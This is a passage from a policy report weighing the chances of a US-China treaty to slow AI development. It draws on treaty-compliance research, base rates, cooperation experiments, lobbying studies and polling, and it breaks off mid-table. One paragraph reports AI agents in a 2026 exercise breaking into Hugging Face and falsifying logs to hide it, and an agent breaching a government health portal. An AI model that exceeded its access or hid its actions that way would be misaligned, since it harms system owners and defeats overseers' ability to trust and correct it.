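Studies also found larger effects when they measured them at signing than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the attention and contact during negotiations may matter more than the legal obligation. If so, talks that produce a weak text could still be worth holding, but a halt would be harder to sustain because it has to last for years after the attention has gone.

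Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. An agreement on an incident channel is probably an exception, since neither side gains much by breaking it.

### What a good compliance record shows

In the early 1990s several scholars argued that enforcement hardly mattered. They had found that states mostly keep their agreements even though nobody punishes violations, most of which come from vague wording or a lack of money and staff. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but disputed the conclusion. States choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore only show that they promised to do what they would have done anyway.

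They compare this to a school board member who counts the mistakes at school concerts. Her board has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent, but she finds that the district's orchestras make no more mistakes than others. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that her orchestras now play easier pieces.

She should have measured difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues call this "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They use a model of two countries with 100 percent tariffs to show why deep treaties need more enforcement. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5 percent cut holds if each country knows that cheating will bring two rounds of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about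 37 percent. The numbers apply only to that model, but the same reasoning suggests that a halt to AI development would need much stronger enforcement than a modest limit.

Early nuclear arms control was shallow by this standard. The 1972 interim agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based long-range missiles, but the United States was building none, and the agreement let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had started. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. START was deeper, cutting the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. But the Soviet Union was falling apart, so nobody knows how many weapons it would have kept without a treaty.

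Downs and colleagues also count the Montreal Protocol as shallow, because most of the cuts in CFCs came before ratification. This example is less convincing, because a comparison that starts at ratification leaves out any cuts made in anticipation of the treaty. DuPont went back to work on substitutes in 1986 because it expected controls, so the prospect of the treaty probably caused some of the early cuts.

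The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required more, and its members violated it more often. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of almost 36,000 tons each, although the limit was 33,000. A Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to the ones it knew about.

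Trade also supports the argument. Under the earlier world trade rules, governments authorised sanctions only once, partly because the accused country could block them. When governments agreed on deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

The agreements that are easiest to get often change the least, which matters when deciding where to put extra effort. Suppose one campaign would add 10 percentage points to the chance of a shallow agreement that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 point. The expected reduction is 0.1 points. Another campaign would add only 0.3 points to the chance of a halt that lowers the risk by 45 points, for an expected reduction of 0.135 points. The second campaign reduces expected risk more, although it will almost certainly fail. But countries are also most tempted to break agreements like a halt,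 so the 45-point figure is right only if someone enforces the halt.

### How agreements end

In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of 234 international agreements and found that most have a fixed duration, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones. About 70 percent of the sample lets members withdraw, and 19 percent has an escape clause, which lets a member temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving. Koremenos thinks this flexibility helps agreements last, because a government that can leave under agreed rules has less reason to cheat or to refuse to join.

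If a treaty allows withdrawal but doesn't set a notice period, the default under international law is 12 months. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) reports that more than half of the agreements in Koremenos's sample set a different period. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, which would be at the 28th percentile for length among 86 agreements in an earlier study. START required six months and New START three. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 and doesn't let a member leave during an armed conflict.

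A short notice period protects a member that fears an outsider is catching up, but it gives the other members less time to respond when one leaves. In Gan's main example, a follower that broke out two years into a pause would need 5.7 months to overtake the leader. Four months' warning would therefore help a lot, provided the departing country kept to the limits until the notice period ended.

States do use these clauses, and a member has left in four of the eight cases Finke examined. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States has withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement twice. Japan's withdrawal ended the naval treaty, and the US withdrawal ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaties that collapsed were those with few important members, and an AI halt between two countries would be in the same position.

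An agreement's feasibility therefore depends heavily on how long it has to last. Finke proposes five years with a possible extension of two, Plan A needs about a decade, and MIRI wants the option of several decades. If an agreement had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year (an invented figure), it would have a 77 percent chance of lasting five years, 60 percent of lasting ten and 21 percent of lasting thirty. Even if all three agreements were equally likely to be signed, MIRI's would be the least feasible because it might have to last the longest.

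### A base rate for an AI limit

Forecasters use a base rate, which is how often events of a given class have happened, as a starting estimate for a new case. None of the collections above can provide one for an AI treaty, because they contain no failed negotiations. You can still estimate a rate by counting how often rivals reached an agreement in a given period, but you have to choose which rivals and which agreements to count.

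The record of nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow is one starting point for estimating the chance that the United States and China sign a binding limit on AI development by October 2031, five years from now. In six of the 16 five-year periods from 1946 to 2025, the two governments signed a major treaty that limited their own nuclear weapons or tests and later came into force (in 1963, 1972, 1987, 1991, 2002 and 2010).

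A second class is treaties between the United States and China. The two countries have had diplomatic relations since 1979, or for about nine five-year periods, and have never signed a bilateral treaty limiting either side's weapons. A third class is more specific to a halt. It covers cases in which the leading rivals both wanted a technology but agreed to stop it before either had it, and there seem to have been none since 1946.

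An event that has never happened may still be possible. A common way to estimate its chance is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If an event happened in s of n periods, its estimated chance of happening in the next period is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

| Reference class | Successes | Periods | Estimate for the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
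| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear limits | 6 | 16 | 39% |
| The same, counting only the deeper cuts of 1987 and 1991 | 2 | 16 | 17% |
| US–Chinese arms limits | 0 | 9 | 9% |
| Rivals stop a technology before either has it | 0 | 16 | 6% |

The highest estimate is seven times the lowest, even though the arithmetic is correct in each case. The lower figures are also sensitive to small changes in assumptions. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited future defences as well as existing ones, and counting it as a success in the last row would double that row's estimate to 11 percent. When a class has no successes, most of the estimate comes from the rule itself. Another standard version of the rule, which adds half a success and half a failure, gives 5 percent for the US–Chinese class instead of 9.

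Averaging the three main classes gives 18 percent, but nearly three quarters of that comes from the Cold War row. The main disagreement is therefore whether Washington and Beijing are more like Washington and Moscow after 1963 or before it. Someone who agrees with Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because inspection exposes too much would give the Cold War row less weight, unless AI chips prove easier to inspect safely than missiles were. These percentages are also only chances of signing. An agreement that nobody ratifies, or that collapses after a year, would count as a success in some of these rows but not under the definition of feasibility used here.

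Base rates are still useful as a check on forecasts. Anyone who puts the chance of a halt by 2031 at 60 percent, or the chance of any binding limit at one in a thousand, should be able to explain what makes AI so different from every class in the table.

### The odds people have stated

The clearest published estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, which wants the agreement. It puts the probability of Plan A "or something like it" at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview that Daniel Kokotajlo recorded on 27 and 28 July 2026. Hamamoto's guide gave 3 to 15 percent for the plan itself. The first range may be higher because it also covers similar deals, such as one without the data centres in Mongolia.

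Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 percent risk of catastrophe even with the plan, so the chance that the plan happens and avoids a catastrophe is about 4 to 17 percent. He says that, overall, he thinks people won't solve the problems of superintelligence in time.

The estimate would be hard to score because it has no deadline and doesn't specify how similar a deal must be to count. The deadline matters because the two countries in the scenario make their deal in 2029, while Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If his median is right, a deal on the scenario's schedule would come too late to prevent that automation, which is its purpose. Much of the probability must therefore come from futures in which AI progress is slower than he expects or governments act sooner.

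He had already changed his mind about how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan by 3 August, when Lawfare recorded an interview with him and billed it as explaining why. In the interview, he called one event since publication very encouraging. A thousand employees of AI companies had signed the July letter asking for governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other countries, and OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. Before that, he said, the companies had basically said they would race ahead. This is probably why he changed his estimate, which would mean he raised it.

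Whether the forecast should have gone up much depends on how you read the letter, since many of the signers want only the option of a pause. That is still more than most companies had previously asked for, and it needs the same inspection technology as an actual pause. But a company gives up little by signing such a letter, and the letter is little evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

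### Assessments without numbers

Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, is much more pessimistic. In an assessment online by early June 2026, it calls cooperation on AI "near impossible" and expects lasting governance, if it comes at all, only after a crisis makes inaction clearly worse than coordination. It argues that the United States has no reason to limit its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Governments also disagree about basic facts, such as what AI systems can do, and often have to rely on the companies for information.

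The argument about China applies only to some treaties, because an inspector who counts chips or measures the data moving between them doesn't need to see any weights. The argument about the United States applies to harms that American companies cause, but not if the US government comes to fear what a Chinese company might build, because no American law can stop the company from building it.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, which appears to date from 2025, Leicht reaches a similar conclusion from American foreign policy. In the twentieth century the United States made concessions to its allies because it wanted to lead a system of institutions, such as NATO and the World Trade Organization. Leicht thinks it has now given up that approach and is unwilling to make even small concessions in return for small contributions to its goals, though it might still make narrow deals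 with individual countries.

Leicht also thinks diplomacy is too slow for AI. Each time a government realises that AI matters more than it thought, it reconsiders everything it has agreed to. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law on consumer products. Once AI became politically important, heads of government took over from the officials who had negotiated the early compromises, and the law nearly failed. A treaty that took five years to write could be disrupted in this way several times.

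Leicht therefore expects agreements that react to a specific problem after it appears. Leicht's model is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and won the support of China and Russia. Leicht admits that the deal didn't last and that treaties written in a hurry can be terrible, citing the Treaty of Versailles.

This is a good case against a broad treaty with many members. It is weaker against a deal between two governments because Washington, according to Leicht, still bargains bilaterally. The Hoffman team's finding about small groups also supports this distinction.

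People who want an agreement aren't much more optimistic about the present. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing and write that nobody is going to implement their draft "tomorrow". They offer it as a goal for AI governance and want it ready for when leaders decide to act. According to Finke, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would prefer slower development but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. None of these people has an obvious reason to understate the odds, though a company that plans to keep building AI has some reason to call an agreement impractical.

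"Near impossible" and "5 to 20 percent" may be compatible estimates. Suppose the chance of an agreement is 1 percent without a crisis and 25 percent with one, and that a crisis is 40 percent likely. The overall chance is then 10.6 percent. Someone with those beliefs could call an agreement near impossible under current conditions and still give it a 5 to 20 percent chance across all the ways the next few years might go. People giving the two estimates would disagree only if they expected different numbers of crises or different reactions to them. Chatham House made its assessment before the AI incidents of the summer of 2026, and conditions have changed since then.

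### How much can forecasters know?

The American ambassador in Moscow was right to doubt the Baruch Plan, but Kennedy was too pessimistic about the 1963 test ban. Two cases don't tell us much about how reliable such forecasts are, and having few cases is a general problem with rare events.

Forecasters show their skill by making many predictions and being right roughly as often as they said they would be. Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, but major agreements between great powers come up only a few times in a generation, and they differ enough that people argue about which ones are comparable.

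Suppose one forecaster gives every proposed treaty a 5 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent. Picking the better forecaster with only a one-in-twenty chance of error would require the results of about 300 comparable proposals. If the forecasts were instead 10.0 and 10.2 percent, the difference that decided between the treaty campaign and safety research in the earlier example, it would require nearly 250,000 proposals, about as many as there are treaties in the world.

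No track record will show that a campaign moved the odds by 0.2 percentage points. Such an estimate can still be meaningful, but it has to come from an argument about how the campaign would work, including whose mind it would change and what that person could then do.

That is one reason why none of the assessments above quantifies what extra effort would add. Another is that nobody can observe the answer. If the two countries sign a treaty in 2030, a forecaster who said 10 percent can record the result, but one who said that a campaign would raise the chance from 10 to 12 percent would need to see the same five years again without the campaign. A published forecast also already includes the work that the forecaster expects other people to do. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 5 to 20 percent presumably assumes that people like its own staff will keep campaigning, so it doesn't show what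 would happen if they stopped or if their budget doubled.

Asking forecasters for two conditional estimates looks like a way out. They could give the chance of an agreement if the American government funds research on inspection, and the chance if it doesn't. But the difference between the two answers isn't the effect of the funding. Here is an invented example in which the funding has no effect at all:

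| | Receptive government | Unreceptive government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government is of this kind | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that it funds the research | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of an agreement, with or without the research | 20% | 1% |

A forecaster who believed this table would be right to put the chance of an agreement at 16 percent if the government funds the research and 3 percent if it doesn't. The funding itself adds nothing to the chance and is only a sign that the government was already willing, but a campaigner who saw these forecasts might conclude that it adds 13 percentage points.

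To avoid this, you would have to ask about a change unrelated to the government's willingness, such as a private donor deciding by coin toss whether to fund the research. Forecasters could answer that question, but their answers would still be guesses, and nobody could check the guess about whichever choice the donor didn't make.

Forecasters can do better with the smaller steps that an agreement would need. For example, they can predict whether a government will let foreign inspectors test their own equipment at one data centre by the end of 2027. The answer will be clear, and it will come soon. People could ask dozens of questions like this, enough to find out who is good at answering them. Some steps are also small enough to repeat. For instance, a researcher can brief half of a group of officials and see whether they change their minds.

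## Experiments and surveys on cooperation and persuasion

Researchers have already run experiments like this on state legislators, and have paid students to play games in which a group must cooperate or lose its money. A campaign for a treaty has to persuade voters or officials, who have to get their government to act, and that government has to reach a deal with a rival and keep it. The games are about the last step, and this section covers them first because persuading governments of the danger achieves little if those governments would still fail to cooperate.

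### How big the danger has to look

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, each player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, without talking to the others. If the group collected €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, everyone risked losing the rest of their money, and the players knew the size of that risk from the start.

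A fair share of the target was €20, half of what each player had. The third column shows the expected payoff for a player who paid nothing in a group that missed the target.

| Risk of losing everything | Kept after paying a fair share and reaching the target | Expected after paying nothing and missing it | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
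| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 percent, the students were right to give up on the target, since reaching it cost more than it was worth. A leader who thinks AI is about that dangerous and that a halt would require large sacrifices may be making the same calculation. Evidence about the danger might change that calculation, but better diplomacy won't.

The top row is more worrying. Those groups faced a 90 percent chance of ruin and could afford to prevent it, but half of them still fell short, most by a small amount.

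### Why an unclear danger point ruins cooperation

Talking seems to help. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a related game in groups of ten. (Barrett is the economist who wrote about self-enforcing treaties.) Before paying anything, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding.

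The players bought poker chips for the group. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group bought too few, each player lost €15.

When the players knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups succeeded. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. When the threshold itself could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, all 20 groups failed. Sixteen of them had bought too few chips to have any chance of success, and the other four had at most a 20 percent chance.

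The reason is the value of a single chip. Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and the others have bought their share. A player who holds back one €1 chip saves 95 cents, since the chip would have paid back 5 cents, but he causes a disaster that costs him €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one missing chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That costs him 15 cents on average, so he gains by holding the chip back. Every player has the same incentive, so the group falls far short.

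An uncertain loss doesn't have this effect, because one missing chip still triggers all of it, whatever it turns out to be.

Pledges didn't solve the problem. Groups that didn't know the threshold pledged 158 chips on average but bought 77. In a questionnaire afterwards, players said they had made their proposals partly to get others to contribute. In groups that knew the threshold, 98 percent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Two of these groups still failed, each because one player bought far fewer chips than they had pledged.

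The follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty a group can stand. Cooperation can hold if holding back a chip costs a player more than it saves:

loss ÷ width of the range ≥ net cost of a chip

With a €15 loss and a net cost of 95 cents, the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide. The experiment included ranges narrower and wider than that.

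| Where the threshold could be | Expected cost of holding back one chip | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. One row further down, no group escaped. (The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they are probably the same 200 students. The middle three rows are the new evidence.)

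### Would a clearer danger point help with AI?

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a cautious guess at a safe level of training. If governments behaved like the students, each would be tempted to go a little further than it had promised, reasoning that the extra step probably wouldn't be the one that leads to loss of control.

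This is an argument for research that locates the danger more precisely, such as tests that show when a model can copy itself or evade its overseers. But such research could make real progress for years before it affects what governments do. In the game, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 did not help, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 made a big difference. Barrett told Climate Central that the uncertainty would have to fall almost to zero, and that for the climate it never can.

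The formula also gives some reason for hope, because a group can tolerate more uncertainty when the loss is bigger. If each player had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, cooperation could have held even with the range of 100 to 200. The experiments didn't test a loss that large, but people who fear extinction think AI threatens a very large loss. For that to help cooperation, leaders have to believe it too. A leader who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the disaster is real will count only a tenth of the loss.

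Negotiators can also set a threshold of their own, even if the point where the danger starts is unknown. For example, a treaty can deny new chips to anyone who trains a model above 10²⁴ FLOP. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend something similar for the climate. They point to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and to the rules that cut oil pollution from tankers, which became more worthwhile for each country as others adopted them. On this evidence, a clear rule with a penalty might help an agreement more than a better estimate of where the danger starts.

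### From students to rival states

The stakes were small, and the €20 set aside for each player in the chip game meant that nobody could lose their own money. The groups played once for real after some practice rounds. Unlike the students, governments deal with each other for decades and can monitor each other and retaliate, so they have more ways to sustain a deal.

Other differences make cooperation on AI harder than in the games. The students took the organisers' word that a threshold existed, while many officials doubt that AI has one. Nobody in the games gained when the group failed, but a country might hope to win the AI race by crossing the threshold first. The players' chips were added together, so a generous player could make up for a stingy one. With AI, a single developer crossing the threshold could be enough to cause the disaster, however careful everyone else is.

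The games are decent evidence of how people who already accept a danger can fail to act on it, but they are almost no help in estimating how often Washington and Beijing would succeed.

### Can outsiders move legislators?

The experiments on persuasion involve real politicians and real votes, which makes them easier to take seriously, though the votes were on small matters.

In 2011 a coalition of groups in Michigan was campaigning for a law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. The political scientist Daniel Bergan worked with them to choose at random which state legislators would get phone calls from constituents. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, reports that legislators assigned to get calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. He had aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls each, and the number made no difference,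 so a few calls were apparently enough.

His earlier experiment on e-mails to New Hampshire legislators found an even larger effect. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, about three e-mails per legislator raised support for a bill by 20 points. The size of the effect is less surprising given that each legislator there represents only about 3,000 people.

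The essay also estimates that changing a vote in the US Congress would take around 2.2 million messages, or $58 million if volunteers' time is given a dollar value. The 90 percent range for the cost is $4 million to $500 million, and a campaign of 19,000 messages would have about a 1 percent chance of changing the result. The estimate rests on one bill in each of two states. It also assumes that every message has the same effect, although in Michigan the whole effect seems to have come from the first couple of dozen calls.

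Bergan expects calls to matter less when an issue is well publicised and the parties have taken sides, as they would on a treaty with China. Bullying in schools was not well publicised, and the parties had not taken sides on it.

Professional lobbying did worse in four experiments reported in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), which involved three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists gave facts about pending bills to randomly chosen legislators, and the researchers then checked which legislators publicly supported the bills.

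| Lobbyist and subject | Support without the lobbyist's facts | Support with them |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen advocate, veterans' bills | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| College lobbyist, education funding | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| The same lobbyist a year later | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Trade association president, student aid | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. In the last three experiments, "support" meant posting a tweet, which hardly any legislator did for anyone, so those results are weak evidence that lobbying fails.

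The veterans' bills are more informative because a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefing to other legislators, also picked at random. Support among those legislators was 26.7 percent. Some of the gap was due to chance in which bills the staffer covered, and after adjusting for this, the researchers estimated his effect at about 4 percentage points. Legislators seem to have used the information when it came from someone with no obvious stake. A campaign for a treaty might therefore do better to explain chip inspection to the staff whom senators already trust than to send its own people to brief senators.

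A one-off briefing may also differ from how lobbying usually works, since lobbyists usually say their influence comes from relationships built over years. Camp and colleagues describe another experiment, by Christian Grose and others, in which lobbying a legislator's staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner.

Campaigners need to get a meeting with officials before they can persuade them in person. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns, but told only some of the offices that they were donors. Senior officials made time three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. Kalla and Broockman noted in a summary for the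 Scholars Strategy Network that these weren't rich or famous donors, who could presumably expect more access. The experiment measured only access, not whether the meetings changed officials' minds.

### Telling politicians what voters think

Some legislators don't know what their constituents want. In 2008 New Mexico's governor called a special session to vote on his spending proposals. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 people in the state and gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted.

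In *Information Spillovers* (2016), the political scientist Alexander Coppock withdrew a claim he had made after reanalysing the data. He had estimated that the total effect was nearly twice as large, because informed legislators had passed the information on to like-minded colleagues. He then found a mistake in his code, and the corrected analysis didn't show that anyone had been influenced second-hand. A campaign that can reach only a few legislators shouldn't count on them to persuade the rest.

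This approach also works only when the public already supports the campaign, because a legislator who learns that her district dislikes a treaty has a reason to vote against it.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to national security. The bills in these experiments were obscure, and the legislators heard little about them from anyone else. On a halt agreement, a US senator would hear from the president, the intelligence agencies, her party and several of the richest companies in the world, so two dozen phone calls would matter much less. There is no known equivalent test in Beijing, where a few party leaders would decide.

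The results are more relevant to the smaller steps. Congress could fund inspection research through a spending bill that few voters hear about, and that vote would probably be much more like the ones in Michigan. The law that stopped American nuclear testing in 1992 also passed as part of a spending bill.

### What the public thinks of slowing AI

If legislators follow public opinion when they know it, public opinion on AI should help people who want a treaty. Finke concludes from the available polls that the public in the United States and Britain plausibly supports limiting AI development, but notes that data for most other countries are sparse.

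American surveys fairly consistently find majority support for limits on AI. In a Rethink Priorities survey of about 2,400 adults in 2023, 51 percent supported a pause on some AI research and 25 percent opposed it. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits, surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn and reported that 64 percent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or none ever. In Britain, a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI found 60 percent in favour of banning AI smarter than humans.

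Campaigners paid for two of these four polls, and people easily agree that something dangerous should be proven safe. None of the questions mentioned drawbacks, such as losing a new medicine or paying for inspectors. All this probably inflated the support, though the effect would have to be large to explain 80 percent.

AI researchers are less keen to slow down. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, about 35 percent said they would be most optimistic about the future if AI progressed more slowly than it was then, and about 38 percent preferred faster progress. Opinion may have shifted since, given events such as the July 2026 letter from inside the industry.

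There is much less evidence for China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 percent of Americans. But the question was about products, and a person can like a translation app and still fear superintelligence. The Chinese sample also leaned towards educated city dwellers, and respondents may be reluctant to criticise something their government promotes.

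### If the other side doesn't stop

The headline questions in those polls left out what China would be doing, which is the first thing an opponent of a treaty would bring up. In 1982 a New York Times/CBS News poll found that a large majority of Americans supported a nuclear freeze, but most of that support disappeared when respondents were asked to suppose that the Soviet Union would end up stronger. The 64 percent majority for holding back superintelligence might shrink in the same way after a few weeks of advertisements about cheating.

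Research on climate agreements is mixed on whether public support depends on other countries taking part. In 2013 Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to compare pairs of imaginary climate treaties. People preferred treaties that covered more countries, cost less and included a small penalty for missing targets. But Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found in 2014 that few people wanted their own country to cut emissions only if others did. People were more willing to punish a country that polluted, particularly one breaking a treaty.

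Climate may be a poor guide, because a country acting alone loses some money by cutting emissions but might lose its security by stopping AI development. The 1982 poll seems a closer comparison. If so, inspections matter to voters as well as to generals, and a campaign should measure support for the deal it is proposing, with the risk that the other side cheats included in the question.

Public support also has little effect if people don't vote on the issue. Through 2025, when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list, hardly anyone said AI. A senator could oppose 64 percent of her voters on an issue like that without hurting her chances of reelection. The incidents of summer 2026 may have changed this. It would be worth finding out, because Congress would probably respond more to voters caring more about AI than to a few more points of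 support.

### Rehearsing the crisis

Simulations are the only studies in this section in which people play governments. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game researchers developed to explore the future of AI, players act as the leaders of rival states and AI companies over several simulated years. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues described in 2024 what facilitators had learned from running 43 games. Racing tended to make the simulated world more dangerous. Players reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

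That fits the theory but can't confirm it. The game's designers decided how dangerous racing would be, and the facilitators had no control group to compare their impressions against. People who sign up for an exercise about AI risk probably take that risk more seriously than the average minister, and they can't lose an election over what they decide in the game.

None of these studies examines the intermediate step, in which a government under pressure at home decides to offer its rival a deal. The lobbying experiments measure effects only as far as a legislator's vote, and the games begin with players who already accept the danger and are already negotiating. Researchers can't run a randomized experiment on the missing step because they can't randomly assign which presidents face a campaign.

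Simulations could test the effect of the extra work more directly than they have so far. Organisers could recruit former officials from both countries, put all of them through the same AI crisis, and give half of the groups a finished draft treaty and a tested inspection plan beforehand. If those groups reached agreements no more often than the others, the case for preparing a draft before a crisis would look weaker. With 40 groups, only a large difference would show up clearly, such as 12 agreements out of 20 against 5 out of 20. The exercise would still be a game, but it would cost very little compared with the campaigns it could inform.

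## What governments and companies did, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, national leaders have met repeatedly to discuss AI and have sometimes signed documents. Three years is a short record, but it is the most direct evidence of what governments will accept and what changes their minds, because these leaders, unlike players in a simulation, can commit their countries.

### Summits, a UN panel and a promise about nuclear weapons

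Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a nonbinding declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a voluntary commitment to say in advance what level of risk would make them stop developing or releasing a model.

The declarations from later summits were less demanding. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign even a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and China backed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but it was so general that signing it required nothing of them. No government at any of the four summits accepted a limit on what its companies could train.

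In 2024 the UN General Assembly passed an American resolution on safe AI and then a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use AI, and each country co-sponsored the other's. In 2025 it created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. The United States was one of only two countries to vote against the panel's members in February 2026, although the panel can only write reports, which don't bind governments.

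American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but they held no second round under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on later talks. Downs and colleagues would call this promise shallow because it required very little change from either government, neither of which had shown any wish to let a machine decide.

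### The summer's incidents and the industry's response

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster.

These incidents matter politically because an American company's agents got into a foreign government's system without anyone in Washington intending it, although nobody died and the incidents were not comparable to Hiroshima. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if agents reached sensitive infrastructure in China or America, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it wasn't under attack. Chatham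 House had called cooperation "near impossible" before officials had these incidents to consider.

The industry was also changing its position. On 12 September, after the employees' July letter "Pacing the Frontier", Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that the industry didn't need to slow down.

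Grace had suggested that Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis meet. By mid-September three of the four had publicly agreed on the aim, but Anthropic and OpenAI committed only to the outside evaluators, the one step a company can take without waiting for others. Verbal agreement among the chief executives was fairly easy to get, but it left the harder steps to governments.

Axios reported that by 14 September President Trump had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In November he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But the same report also describes pressure in the other direction from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who published an essay on 22 November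 about the danger of losing control of AI, and from Representative Yassamin Ansari, who responded by calling for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng spent eight hours in talks at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. (The Geneva meeting of 2024 came earlier but was separate from trade.)

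Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The White House published the results late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its version on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
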